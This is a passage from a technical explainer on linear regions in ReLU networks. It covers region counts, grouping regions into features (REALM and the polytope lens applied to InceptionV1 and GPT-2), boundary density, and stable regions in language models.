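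Monke and colleagues treat RENTT's figures as the ground truth, but part of the disagreement is about definitions. RENTT doesn't measure contributions against a baseline of average inputs, and they acknowledge that "importance" can mean different things. A local map is exact only until a neuron switches. In a very small region, it describes the effect of very small input changes, which may not be what someone wants from an explanation.

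The number of data points at each leaf of a tree also shows where the network had little data to learn from. Some trees showed that a network applied a single linear rule to all its data, and was therefore more complicated than the task required. However, if a new input follows a branch that RENTT left out, one has to go back to the original network.

### How many regions there are

Suppose a plane already contains k lines, and we add another that crosses each of them at a different point. The crossings divide the new line into k + 1 pieces, and each piece splits one region in two, so the new line adds k + 1 regions. Starting from the undivided plane, ten lines give 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 regions, and 100 lines give 5,051.

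The same reasoning works in more dimensions. If n hyperplanes are in general position, meaning that no two are parallel and no more of them than necessary meet at any point, they divide a space of d dimensions into

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

regions, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n hyperplanes. When there are at least as many dimensions as hyperplanes, this sum equals 2ⁿ, so every combination of on and off occurs somewhere. A single layer of 128 neurons that takes 784-pixel images can therefore have 2¹²⁸ regions, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

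More layers raise the limit further. In *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) give an upper bound that is the product of such sums, one for each layer. With two inputs and two layers of ten neurons, the bound is 56 × 56 = 3,136 regions. The same 20 neurons in a single layer can produce at most 211.

Real networks have far fewer regions than these bounds allow. Hanin and Rolnick proved that when a network starts with random weights, the number of activation patterns is on average at most about the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs. This limit does not depend on the number of layers, and is about 400 for 20 neurons and two inputs. In their experiments, the count also stayed near this limit during training, even when the network had to memorise its data, which should require as many regions as possible.

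Qi and colleagues trained small networks on randomly labeled points and made the task harder by adding points, while keeping the architecture and training method the same. The networks ended up with markedly fewer regions on the harder tasks, and in the hardest cases they often failed to separate the classes. A low region count therefore doesn't show that the network found a simple solution, because training may have failed.

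Neither result makes it possible to list the regions of an image classifier. Qi and colleagues studied only networks with few inputs. Hanin and Rolnick's limit doesn't narrow the count for networks with many inputs. With 784 inputs and 128 neurons, for example, 128⁷⁸⁴ is far more than the 2¹²⁸ patterns that the neurons can form.

### How often two inputs share a region

The number of data points in each region matters more for explanation than the total number of regions. The tree for the network that rates cars has 398 nodes, and so at most 398 leaves. The data set contains 1,728 cars, so an explanation of one region applies to more than four cars on average.

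Images almost never share a region with one another. Sattelberg and colleagues trained four networks on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. The simplest had one hidden layer of 128 neurons and classified 96% of the test images correctly. Even for simple networks like this one, fewer than 1% of the images shared a region with another image. They cite earlier work that found the same pattern in other networks and data sets.

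A single region therefore cannot be a feature in such a network. A label such as "slanted stroke" applies to thousands of images, and nearly all of them lie in different regions. OpenBox's consistency guarantee would also cover almost no pairs of real images. Getting features from regions requires a rule for grouping the regions.

### Grouping by activation pattern or by local map

One option is to group regions with similar activation patterns. In *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014) trained a network with three hidden layers on MNIST. For each of the 10,000 test images, they recorded which of the 1,000 neurons in the last hidden layer were on, ignoring how active they were. When they plotted the patterns so that similar ones lay close together, the images formed ten clusters, one for each digit. The same layer showed no clusters before training.

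Srivastava and colleagues then classified each test image by finding the training images with the most similar patterns and taking their most common label. This gave 158 errors, compared with 161 for the network's own output. So on MNIST, the on/off states alone contain nearly all the information needed to tell the digits apart.

Photographs gave a different result. On a set with 100 classes, the network's own output was wrong for 34.5% of images. Comparing images by their activation values gave 37.5% errors, and comparing them by their patterns gave 43.6%. The strength of the activations contained useful information that the patterns left out. (This network used maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums, so the patterns recorded which sum was largest.)

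Sattelberg and colleagues grouped regions by their local maps instead. For each of the ten digits, they collected the weights that produce that digit's score, one set per training image. They clustered these sets and replaced each one with its cluster's average. The table shows how accurately the four networks classified the test images after this change.

| Maps kept per digit | One hidden layer | Small convolutional network | Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 |
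|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.8% | 67.7% | 9.7% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 92.3% | 86.4% | 96.6% | 81.7% |
| 100 | 94.3% | 93.8% | 96.9% | 84.6% |
| 10,000 | 95.5% | 97.0% | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| Original network | 96.0% | 98.1% | 99.1% | 98.9% |

For the simplest network, one linear rule per digit was 86.8% accurate. For Inception-v3, a much larger image classifier, one rule per digit was no better than guessing, but ten per digit were 96.6% accurate. So tens of thousands of different local maps can be highly repetitive.

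These figures probably make the groups look simpler than they are. To choose a rule for a test image, the method runs the original network on it, computes the exact local map, and finds the nearest average, so the choice of rule can contain information about the digit. Inception-v3's jump from 9.7% to 96.6% suggests that it does, since the extra rules help only if the method picks the right one for each image.

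Changing the network can also merge regions. Plate and colleagues did this to speed up optimisation software, which can slow down a lot when a problem includes a network with many regions. They adjusted the biases of neurons that were almost always on or almost always off so that these neurons stopped switching. They also merged neurons that tended to be on for the same inputs. On a chemical engineering problem, this cut computing time by 40% to 50% and the solutions stayed within 1% of the reference, so many of the original regions evidently made little difference to the result.

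### From many regions to a few regimes

In *REALM*, Cheng, Na and Li (2026) combine grouping with simple models that a person can inspect. They first train a student network to imitate the network they want to explain, the teacher. The student has a single hidden layer of 256 or 512 neurons, so it has far fewer regions and shorter activation patterns than a deep network.

Next, they cluster the student's activation patterns into between 10 and 150 groups, which they call regimes. Each regime is a union of the student's regions. In the clustering, a mismatch between patterns at a neuron counts for more when that neuron is on for the input. They then fit one linear model per regime. For most inputs, nearly all of the prediction comes from a single regime's model. Finally, they train a simple linear classifier, the explanatory gate, to predict the regime directly from the input, so that a person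 can see why an input belongs to one regime and not another.

The table compares REALM with a single linear model, the student, and the teacher. The first two rows show the typical size of an error, so lower is better. The last row shows AUC, a measure of classification quality that is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Task | Regimes | One linear model | REALM | Student | Teacher |
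|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bike rentals | 50 | 203.5 | 142.3 | 90.4 | 89.5 |
| House prices | 150 | 0.830 | 0.608 | 0.525 | 0.515 |
| Forest type | 30 | 0.937 | 0.963 | 0.991 | 0.995 |

The student is exactly linear within each of its regions, so the difference between the student and REALM roughly measures how much performance is lost by merging. On these tasks, REALM closes about half to three-quarters of the gap between a single linear model and the student. On MNIST, it nearly matches the teacher.

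Merging also weakens the link to the original network. A regime consists of the student's regions, and the student only imitates the teacher. The regime's linear model then only approximates the student. The explanations are not short either: in the largest regime, the model for forest type used all 54 measurements, and the one for MNIST used about 2,290 of 2,304 inputs. (On image tasks, these inputs are features that the student has learned, so the models are not linear in the pixels.)

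Merging produces rules that each cover many inputs and can be compared. For example, the model raises its estimate for older houses in one regime of the housing data and lowers it in another, which no single linear model could do.

On images, some regimes also seem to have a recognisable theme. The MNIST regimes appear to group digits by handwriting style. One contains strongly slanted 1s, and another contains thin, upright 1s. In a set of small photographs, one regime contains close-ups of dogs' heads, and another has mostly white dogs on blue backgrounds together with bluish trucks. Cheng and colleagues identified these themes by looking at sample images from selected regimes, and did not test whether other people would describe the regimes the same way.

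These regimes differ from the clusters that Srivastava and colleagues found, which matched the digits. The choice of layer may explain the difference, since they used the last of three hidden layers, where patterns should be closest to the network's answer. Cheng and colleagues also tested whether an input's regime alone was enough to predict the answer. They replaced each linear model with the average answer in its regime, and the predictions got worse on all six of their data sets.

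Using more regimes allows a closer fit but leaves fewer data points for each model. For house prices and forest types, accuracy kept improving up to 200 regimes, the most that Cheng and colleagues tried. For bike rentals, it peaked at ten. The explanatory gate did much worse on house prices than on the other tasks, which suggests that the borders between the 150 house-price regimes are hard to describe with a simple rule.

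REALM merges regions based only on their activation patterns, without comparing their local maps. Similar patterns don't guarantee similar maps. In the XOR network, regions 101 and 111 differ in one neuron but have opposite slopes. Cheng and colleagues infer from REALM's accuracy that the student is approximately linear within each regime. That is plausible for MNIST, but much less so for bike rentals, where REALM's typical error is more than one and a half times the student's.

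## Groups of neighbouring regions as features in InceptionV1 and GPT-2

REALM groups the regions of a small student network. Black and colleagues wanted to group regions in the networks people use, and they gave a reason to expect that regions with similar patterns also have similar local maps. If they are right, one can group the regions of a large network without computing any local maps. They developed this approach, which they call the polytope lens, in response to the faults of neurons and directions as features. They tested it on InceptionV1 and on GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019.

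### The argument for groups of regions

The argument starts from polysemantic neurons, which language models have too. One neuron in GPT-2 Medium responds strongly to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small", "lame" and "tired", and to prepositions such as "of" and "in". Black and colleagues accept that directions are often better features than single neurons, and that at least some have a clear meaning.

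They object to treating features as directions because scaling an activation can change its meaning. If a feature is a direction, an activation's length along it should reflect only the feature's strength or the network's confidence in it. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same number changes their overall length but not their direction, so the meaning should stay the same. But when they scaled up the activations in a hidden layer of InceptionV1 for a photograph of a cougar, the network's answer changed to cheetah.

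In a network with no activation functions and no biases, doubling a layer's activations would double every output score and leave the ranking alone. Adding ReLU would not change that, because ReLU(c·t) equals c·ReLU(t) for any positive c. The ranking can change only because neurons also have biases. As an invented example, let the activation have length a along some direction, and suppose that later layers compute these scores:

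cougar = a
cheetah = 3·ReLU(a − 1)

At a = 1, the score is 1 for cougar and 0 for cheetah, so the answer is cougar. At a = 2, the scores are 2 and 3, so the answer is cheetah. The second neuron's bias of −1 sets the threshold at which it switches on, and scaling moves the activation past that threshold.

Some readers thought the experiment unfair, since nobody should expect a network to behave normally when its activations are far larger than usual. Black and colleagues agree, and say this is their point. A direction has a reliable meaning only within some range of lengths, and the view that features are directions gives no way to tell where that range ends. They proposed that region boundaries mark its limits, but their own measurements only partly supported this. They also concede that the mistake was mild, since a cheetah is another big cat. Scaling often, though not always, leads to a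 related category.

Regions avoid the problem of scale because the local map is the same everywhere inside a region. The input to InceptionV1's inception5a layer is a list of 40,768 numbers, one for each of 832 channels at each of 49 positions in the image. All the neurons from that layer to the output divide the space of possible inputs to the layer into regions. A region's activation pattern lists which neurons pass a signal on, so it also records a route through the later layers.

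Single regions are too small to be features, as the MNIST networks showed, so Black and colleagues define a feature as a group of nearby regions with similar local maps. They expect two regions that share a face to have similar maps because the regions differ in the state of only one neuron. Regions whose activation patterns differ in only a few places should also have similar maps, so a network that needs to treat two inputs alike can place them in nearby regions.

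### How similar neighbouring maps are

The size of the difference between neighbouring maps is easy to work out. When a neuron switches on, it adds one term to the local map, which is its incoming weights multiplied by its outgoing weights. To measure the difference between two maps, Black and colleagues suggest the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a single switch, this equals the length of the incoming weights times the length of the outgoing weights. (In a deep network, the local maps from the input to the neuron and from the neuron to the output take the place of the weights.)

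In the XOR network, switching on h2 changes the map by 1.41 × 2, or about 2.83. This change is twice as long as the map in region 101 and points in the opposite direction, so it reverses that map.

In a large network with a wide layer, neighbouring regions can have very similar maps, even though switching h2 reverses the map in a small network. Suppose 500 neurons are on and each contributes a term of the same length, with the terms pointing in unrelated directions. The terms largely cancel, so the whole map is only about √500, or 22, times as long as one term. Switching one neuron changes the map by about 4.5%. Switching fifty changes it by about √(50/500), or 32%, so the maps become less similar as more neurons switch.

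That calculation assumes that no neuron matters much more than the others, as Black and colleagues do in their caveat about unusually large weights. Lee Sharkey, one of the two lead authors, wrote in a forum reply that the difference between neighbouring maps can be arbitrarily large if nothing limits the size of a network's weights, because the neuron at the boundary may have arbitrarily large weights. One has to measure whether a trained network satisfies the assumption.

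Similar local maps also do not guarantee similar meanings. If two activations lie close together and go through similar maps, the results also lie close together, but Black and colleagues say only that the activations then probably mean similar things. The reverse inference, from similar meanings to nearby activations, is even weaker, because two photographs of cats can lie far apart in input space although the network eventually treats them alike. The researchers call this representational convergence, and they use representational divergence for cases where a network separates inputs that started close together.

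The XOR network maps (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are 1.41 apart, to the same point in the plane of h1 and h2, but gives different answers for (0.2, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.3), which are only 0.14 apart. A feature can therefore be one compact group of regions in a late layer and several scattered groups in an earlier one. Under the definition that requires a feature's regions to lie close together, the scattered groups would count as several features that only later layers combine.

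### What the clusters contained

Black and colleagues predicted that small enough parts of activation space would each have one meaning, even where the neurons are polysemantic. To find such parts, they used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups data points that lie densely together. It does not require the number of clusters in advance, and it can leave isolated points unclustered.

For InceptionV1, each of many images gave one point, made up of the values of all the channels at one fixed position in the network. For GPT-2 small, the points came from six evenly spaced tokens in each 1,024-token text, excluding the first 100 tokens. Sharkey explained that the clustering used the entire hidden layer of the model's feed-forward block (the part of each GPT-2 layer built from ordinary neurons), so each token gave a point with 3,072 coordinates.

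Most of the clusters had a single recognisable meaning. In a middle layer of InceptionV1, some clusters contained particular kinds of animal. In GPT-2 small, some contained a particular token and others contained strings of DNA letters. In its later layers, some contained words for particular emotional states.

They then repeated the test on GPT-2 small using only the activation patterns. They replaced each value with a 1 or a 0 and measured the distance between two tokens by counting the neurons in different states. The clusters again had clear meanings. Some in early layers put "http" and "https" together, and one in a later layer grouped different terms for groups of patients in medical trials.

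Black and colleagues found this mildly surprising, because the patterns leave out how active each neuron is. Their explanation is that every 1 or 0 is also an inequality, and many inequalities confine the activation to a small area. In the five-feature network, for example, a point along direction 1 with the pattern 10000 must have a strength between 0.4 and about 1.3. In GPT-2 small, 3,072 inequalities apply to only 768 numbers, so the patterns can preserve a lot of information about size, though not necessarily all of it, as Srivastava and colleagues showed with photographs.

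It is unclear how much the clusters prove, because the researchers themselves judged whether each cluster had one meaning and said only that a majority did. They showed randomly chosen examples from the larger InceptionV1 clusters, which guards against picking only the best ones, but a cluster of a few dozen similar images is easy to label. The choice of clustering algorithm may also matter, although Black and colleagues think any reasonable one would work. One reader reported that the maintainer of a common HDBSCAN program advises against using it directly on data with as many as 768 dimensions.

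The models were also small and old. InceptionV1 dates from 2014, and GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters. Even the Llama model that Arora and colleagues studied, with 8 billion parameters, is small by the standards of 2026. GPT-2 also uses a smooth activation function, so labelling each of its neurons 0 or 1 only approximates the neuron's state.

### Directions with one meaning

One test in the same paper favoured directions. Black and colleagues reasoned that on a strong version of their view, even the best directions should cross many boundaries and might change meaning along the way. To look for good directions, they extracted 64 from layer 4 of GPT-2 small using non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). This method approximates a table of activations with sums of a limited number of patterns and allows no negative amounts.

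Separately, the researchers clustered tokens by activation pattern and labelled each cluster. For each NMF direction, they found the tokens whose activations were closest to it in direction and looked up which clusters those tokens belonged to. The directions largely had one meaning each. If a direction had several, tokens from several unrelated clusters should have appeared among the closest matches. The researchers found directions like this in InceptionV1 as well.

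They concluded that some directions keep the same meaning in every region of a layer, which implies that the local maps in those regions are alike in the respects that matter. This is consistent with defining a feature as a group of regions, because a group can be very large. But when a direction has the same meaning everywhere, describing the feature in terms of regions adds little.

The similarity measure does not depend on an activation's length, so the test covered the lengths that occur naturally and left out the stretched activations of the cougar experiment. The researchers also looked only at the closest matches for each direction. One would expect problems among the weaker matches, since Shabalin and Piotrowski later found that a neuron's weaker activations fall into several clusters of meaning.

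Black and colleagues call their proposal a modification of the directions view. The two views match exactly inside one region, and activations in nearby regions usually point in similar directions. They acknowledge that a direction with one meaning everywhere is much easier to reason about than one whose meaning holds only locally, and they are not sure whether the gains justify the added difficulty.

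### Layer normalisation

Black and colleagues also published their work as a forum post on 23 September 2022, where readers raised several objections. One concerned layer normalisation, a step in language models that InceptionV1 does not have. GPT-2 applies it to the residual stream before each of its main operations, subtracting the average of all the values from each one and then dividing by their standard deviation. For example, (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22).

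This rescaling preserves an activation's direction, so it would not disrupt features that are directions, but it could move an activation from one region to another. The amount of rescaling also depends on everything the model is representing at the time, so the model could hardly correct for it. The commenter suggested that training should therefore favour meaningful directions over meaningful regions.

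Sharkey thought this reasonable and said that the team had not considered layer normalisation much. He added that directions and regions can both be meaningful. If every boundary passes through the origin, each region contains all positive multiples of its points, so it is essentially a set of directions. He thought the nonlinear steps inside each layer would still need explaining.

*Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic*, a later post, explains the geometry. LayerNorm gives all vectors practically the same length, so they lie on a sphere. Vectors that point in the same direction from the origin land on the same point of that sphere, whatever their original length. The boundaries of the next feed-forward layer divide the sphere's surface into patches, and each direction falls in exactly one patch. The layer therefore applies the same local map to every vector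 along a direction. The post calls a direction monosemantic in this technical sense, although a person might still find several meanings in it.

The post concludes that researchers can interpret directions in GPT-2 without worrying that a stronger activation will land in a different region. It warns that this problem might make a model trained without layer normalisation harder to interpret. In the comments, a reader pointed out that the result applies to a direction on its own. The residual stream usually contains many features at once, and the others may push the vector into a different patch. The author agreed.

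For example, suppose a stream has three numbers, feature A has the direction (1, −1, 0) and feature B has the direction (1, 1, −2). A neuron computes −x2 − 0.5, where x2 is the second value after normalisation.

| Contents of the stream | After normalisation | Neuron's total | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone, at any strength | (1.22, −1.22, 0) | 0.72 | on |
| A and B, equally strong | (1.22, 0, −1.22) | −0.5 | off |
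| A ten times as strong as B | (1.33, −1.09, −0.24) | 0.59 | on |

Layer normalisation removes the overall size of the stream, but the relative strengths of A and B still determine the region. Strengthening one feature while the rest stay the same can therefore move the vector across a boundary. One proposal in the comments was to rotate a normalised vector gradually towards a chosen direction in real models and measure how smoothly the layer's output changes. If the output changed smoothly, researchers could ignore the regions.

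The result also covers only one feed-forward layer at a time. The layer adds its output to the residual stream. Making the stream ten times as large leaves that output unchanged, so the output makes up a smaller part of the total and the next layer receives a vector that points in a slightly different direction. Scaling can therefore still affect GPT-2's answer, though less directly than in InceptionV1. *Re-Examining LayerNorm* lists layer normalisation among the nonlinear steps that researchers tend to overlook. Attention, which combines information from different words, causes a further difficulty because it multiplies activations from different positions together. Black and colleagues left open how to define regions for it.

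### Whether clusters are evidence for regions

Another commenter separated two claims that the clustering tests might support. The modest claim is that a model gives similar inputs similar activations. The bolder claim is that if you project activations onto a single polysemantic direction, the resulting values fall into separate groups, each with its own meaning. The commenter found the modest claim intuitive, but said the bolder one would be surprising and would strongly support the polytope lens.

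According to Sharkey, the team clustered whole lists of values, so the results support only the modest claim. This is a weakness because clusters of similar inputs should also appear if features are directions. Two activations that contain the same features in similar amounts would then lie close together. Black and colleagues explain the clusters by saying that networks are approximately smooth functions, which they note is also why searching for an activation's nearest neighbours works.

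Neuron 233 of inception5a would be a good case for the stronger test. The test would check whether the neuron's values for many dog noses fall in a different range from its values for many metal poles. The two ranges probably overlap at the top, since both objects appear among the images that activate the neuron most.

Another commenter doubted that regions add anything to a more familiar description, whose basic units are the functions from the network's inputs to its activations. In this description, each region is one linear piece of such a function, and a feature describes the inputs that bring some neuron or direction close to its maximum. Scaling an activation means evaluating later functions outside the range where training fitted them, so it is unsurprising that they behave abnormally there. The description also applies easily to smooth functions, which have no linear pieces.

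In reply, Sharkey pointed to earlier work that extends regions to smooth functions. He said the team wanted to relax the assumption that near-maximal activation defines a feature, and he and the commenter agreed that there is more to know about a function than where it is largest. He accepted that there were many ways to see why the scaling result was unsurprising. The team had meant it only as a problem for people who treat features as directions without limiting the range of lengths.

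The function and the regions contain the same information, but the function makes it easier to see how much the output changed, while the regions make it easier to see whether the network is still applying the same rule. In the XOR network, moving from s = −1 to s = 0.4 crosses a region boundary, but the output z stays at 0. Moving from s = 0.6 to s = 0.9 crosses no boundary, but z rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

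*On polytopes*, another critical post, argues that the time needed to list the regions grows exponentially, and that some questions about a single region, such as how many edges it has, may be just as intractable in high dimensions. This matters less for the clustering tests, which never list regions and use only the patterns of inputs that occur.

The other problem is that individual regions are noisy. The post gives the example of approximating the curve y = sin(x) with straight lines. Eight equal pieces between 0 and π stay within 0.02 of the curve. If we move every interior joint half a piece to the right and add one more near the start, the approximation is at least as accurate, but no joint is where it was. The position of a particular boundary may therefore be an accident of training. Grouping regions should remove some of this noise, provided the groups do not depend on exactly where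 the small boundaries fall.

### Combining features

The most damaging objection is that regions provide no way to combine features. A commenter asked how they would help someone take what many photographs of sunny days have in common and add it to a photograph of a duck. If features are directions, one can add the "sunny" direction to the activation for the duck. Clusters would instead put sunny ducks, cloudy ducks and sunny beaches in separate groups, with nothing to connect the sunny ones.

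The number of groups grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten independent yes-or-no attributes need ten directions, but they form 1,024 combinations, and each combination may need its own group of regions. Suppose each attribute is present half the time and a researcher needs 100 examples to recognise an attribute or a group. About 200 examples would be enough to study all ten attributes separately, while 1,024 groups would take over 100,000. A list of groups also has no entry for a combination that never occurred in the data.

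Black and colleagues acknowledged this problem. They compared clustering to a dictionary of directions in which only one entry can be active at a time, whereas a sparse autoencoder can use many. Sharkey called this a major question that researchers must answer before regions can be really useful. He also qualified the clustering results, writing that a small part of activation space may have one meaning at one level of description, but that this meaning can itself be a combination of features.

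The researchers give a reason why some combinations might need groups of their own. Each combination of features in superposition interferes differently, so it is hard to predict without running the network which neurons switch on. In the five-feature network, for example, features 1 and 3 together produce the pattern of feature 2. Someone who knew only the separate features would get that case wrong but could get it right with a list of groups. The number of the 1,024 combinations that need separate treatment depends on how often this happens. Most combinations do not need it if features are rare and interference is small.

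As a remedy, Black and colleagues propose looking for directions among the activation patterns instead of clusters. A pattern is a list of ones and zeros, so one can search for a dictionary of partial patterns that add up to the observed patterns, much as a sparse autoencoder does for activations. The sunny photographs might share the states of one set of neurons, and the duck photographs those of another. A commenter had the same idea and suggested making the duck picture sunnier by switching the relevant neurons into the states they have on sunny days. Since a pattern can cover several layers, Sharkey described the result as directions in a space of pathways through the network.

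Sharkey thought adding partial patterns would work if they involved different neurons, but he strongly expected them to overlap and said he did not yet know how to get around this. In the five-feature network, addition can fail even without overlap. The separate patterns for features 1 and 3 add up to 10100, which matches none of the network's regions. An edit that forced neurons 1 and 3 on and the rest off would put the network into a state that no input to that layer could produce.

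Sharkey's later work looked for parts that combine more easily. In further forum replies, he discussed experiments with autoencoders that learn dictionaries of directions. In the June 2025 interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Filan (2025) spoke with him about a method for finding a network's mechanisms by splitting up its parameters, rather than starting from regions or directions in activation space.

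## Whether meaning changes where region boundaries lie

Regions are harder to combine than directions, but they might justify the extra work if their boundaries show where meaning changes. Black and colleagues predicted that a trained network would have more boundaries between inputs of different classes than between inputs of the same class. Researchers can check this prediction without judging what a group of inputs has in common, which the clustering tests required.

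Two reasons have been given for expecting meaning to change at region boundaries. First, the thresholds that remove interference in superposition put boundaries between features that would otherwise activate one another. Second, a classifier has to separate classes that no single flat boundary can divide. ReLU helps by folding the data, since it sets a neuron's output to zero for every input on the side where the neuron is off, and the folds should lie near where classes meet.

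### Boundary density

Each boundary is where a neuron switches on or off, so one can estimate how many boundaries lie between two activations by counting the neurons that are on for one and off for the other. Activations from different classes tend to lie further apart, so they would have more boundaries between them even if the boundaries were evenly spread. Black and colleagues therefore divided the count by the straight-line distance between the two activations to get the *boundary density*.

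The XOR network is small enough to do this by hand, using its inputs as the points. The inputs (0,1) and (1,0) have the feature "exactly one input is on", and (0,0) and (1,1) do not.

| Pair of inputs | Same class? | Neurons that differ | Distance | Boundary density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1) and (1,0) | yes | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| (0,0) and (1,1) | yes | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (0,0) and (0,1) | no | 2 | 1 | 2 |
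| (0,1) and (1,1) | no | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The density is lower within the classes than between them, as predicted. But the count is based only on the neurons' states at the endpoints. On the straight line from (0,0) to (1,1), neuron z switches on and then off again, so it is in the same state at both ends. Counting those two switches would raise the density for that pair to 2.83, the highest in the table.

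In InceptionV1, the density was also lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes. The difference was small, and the chart makes it look larger by starting its axis at 80% of the average. However, it was very unlikely to be due to chance (a standard test of whether two averages differ gave t = −14.7 and p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶). An untrained network did not have a lower density within classes, and in the trained one the difference grew towards the output. Black and colleagues expected this growth because early layers represent lines and curves, and two photographs of dogs may have few of those in common. Later layers represent things like fur and dog faces, which are more closely tied to the class.

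A tiny p-value shows that a difference exists but does not measure its size. Dividing the number of boundaries by distance may also not fully remove the effect of distance. Suppose that all activations had the same length and that the boundaries passed through the origin at random angles. The number of boundaries between two activations would then be proportional to the angle between them, while the straight-line distance would grow more slowly than the angle. The density of boundaries would be about 6% higher between two activations 90 degrees apart than between two activations 60 degrees apart, whatever the activations meant. The untrained network does not rule this out, because its activations for different classes may not have been further apart than those for the same class.

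Black and colleagues also measured the density along the path from one image's activation to another's, sampling 150 random points around each position. The density tended to be highest in the middle, where the network's answer passed through several other classes, but they describe the trend as relatively weak. When they averaged 200 such paths, the curve was flatter in the later layers, where the comparison of pairs had found the largest difference.

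### Boundaries and the size of an activation

If region boundaries limit the range in which a direction keeps its meaning, the network's answer should change when a growing activation passes through an area dense with boundaries. In another test of this, Black and colleagues scaled activations in an early layer of InceptionV1, using an example whose classification changed from cougar to cheetah. They plotted boundary density alongside the scores for each class.

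The density of boundaries peaked when they shrank the activation about halfway to the origin. As they enlarged the activation, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, yet the network's answer still changed many times. The peak also appeared when they replaced the activation with random noise, so it probably has little to do with what an activation means. An untrained network showed no peak, but it is a poor comparison because it gave the same answer at every scale, possibly because of a quirk in their version of InceptionV1.

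Boundaries thin out far from the origin because few neurons switch there. If we multiply an activation by t, a neuron in the next layer has the total t·a + b, where a is its weighted sum for the original activation and b is its bias. It can switch only once, at t = −b/a. With a bias of −1, a neuron with a = 2 switches at t = 0.5, and a neuron switches as late as t = 10 only if a is as small as 0.1.

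The network's answer can also change where no neuron switches on or off. In the invented example with the scores cougar = a and cheetah = 3·ReLU(a − 1), the neuron turns on at a = 1, but cheetah overtakes cougar only at a = 1.5, in the middle of a region. The place where two classes tie is a *decision boundary*, and it need not coincide with a region boundary. Black and colleagues concluded that dense boundaries show how far one can shrink an activation before its meaning may change, but not how far one can stretch it.

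### How regions form and settle during training

The two kinds of boundary need not coincide, but training seems to bring them together. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) studied networks that start to do well on new inputs long after they have fitted their training data. They counted how many neuron boundaries cut through a small neighbourhood around each of many points. Near the training data, this number rose and later fell as the regions moved towards the decision boundary, where neuron boundaries ended up much denser than elsewhere. This shift happened sooner with more training data.

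This supports the prediction about boundaries more directly than the InceptionV1 test, because it shows where the boundaries are and not just how many separate a pair of images. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2024) add that the late fall in the number of regions near the data coincides with greater resistance to adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to fool the network. They also point out that nobody has a good theory of how regions move during training, even for shallow networks.

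Qi and colleagues tracked the exact number of regions during training. On a simple task with two crescent-shaped classes, the regions became finer as the decision boundary took shape. With 500 randomly labelled points, the count dropped from 1,151 to about 950 in the first ten passes through the data, then rose to more than 4,200. With 10,000 such points, where the networks failed to separate the classes, the count fell to about 41.

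Networks can learn to tell images apart with far fewer regions than ordinary classifiers have. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, counted regions in a flat slice of input space through three images from different classes. On MNIST, a classifier trained with labels had 12,817 regions and was 88.0% accurate. SimCLR trains a network without labels by teaching it to represent two altered copies of one image alike and different images differently. A network trained this way had 4,297 regions and was 83.5% accurate.

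Muthivhi and van Zyl also tested what happens when a network stops distinguishing its inputs. A related method, SimSiam, only trains the network to represent altered copies of an image similarly, so it needs a special component to keep the network from representing every image in nearly the same way. When they removed this component, about 95% of the regions disappeared within about 150 training steps. The usual warning sign is a fall in the variation between representations, which began only after about 400 steps. Boundaries therefore seem to disappear when a network no longer needs to tell inputs apart, even though their number is a poor guide to how well a network distinguishes inputs.

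Neurons' on/off states usually settle before the weights do. In *Regime Change Hypothesis*, Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026) proved that for almost any weights and any input, a small enough change to the weights leaves the input's activation pattern unchanged. They then trained 18 combinations of network and data set. After every batch of training examples, they recorded how far the weights had moved and what share of neurons had changed state on a fixed set of inputs. They scaled both curves to a common range and compared their averages over all of training.

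The average total change in the weights was 3.85 times that in the patterns, which does not mean that the patterns settled 3.85 times sooner. Four transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) had ratios between 7 and 12, which raised the average considerably, and the median ratio was about 2.7. In a simple network trained on MNIST, the patterns settled more slowly than the weights. All the networks used ReLU, and in the transformers the researchers tracked only the feed-forward blocks. For such networks, though, late training seems mostly to adjust the local maps, while the assignment of inputs to regions stays roughly the same.

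### Stable regions in language models

Counting neurons treats every boundary as equally important. Another approach is to change an activation gradually and see where the model's output changes. Heimersheim and Mendel did this with GPT-2 in *Interim research report* (2024) and found *activation plateaus*, ranges over which changes to an activation barely affect the output. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues studied the same effect in newer models in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) and called the areas where it occurs *stable regions*.

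Their method uses two prompts. The researchers ran each one through the model and recorded the residual stream after the first layer, at the last token. Call these activations A and B. They then computed mixtures of the two,

A + α·(B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1. At α = 0.25, for example, the mixture is three-quarters A and one-quarter B. They ran the model on the first prompt again, replaced A with the mixture, and measured how far the residual stream after the last layer had moved:

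d(α) = ‖F(A + α·(B − A)) − F(A)‖

Here F is the rest of the model running on the first prompt, and the double bars mean the length of the difference. Dividing d(α) by d(1) gives a curve that starts at 0 and ends at 1.

One pair of prompts began with "The house at the end of the street was" and ended with either "very" or "in". The model's top prediction for the next word was "quiet" after "very" and "a" after "in". The curve was flat, jumped sharply, then flattened again. The difference between the scores of the two predicted words changed in much the same way, so the jump reflected a change in the model's next-word prediction. For a pair that differed only in whether a cloud was of "mist" or "dust", the curve was nearly a straight line. Janiak and colleagues infer that the activations for the first pair lie in different stable regions and that those for the second pair lie in the same one.

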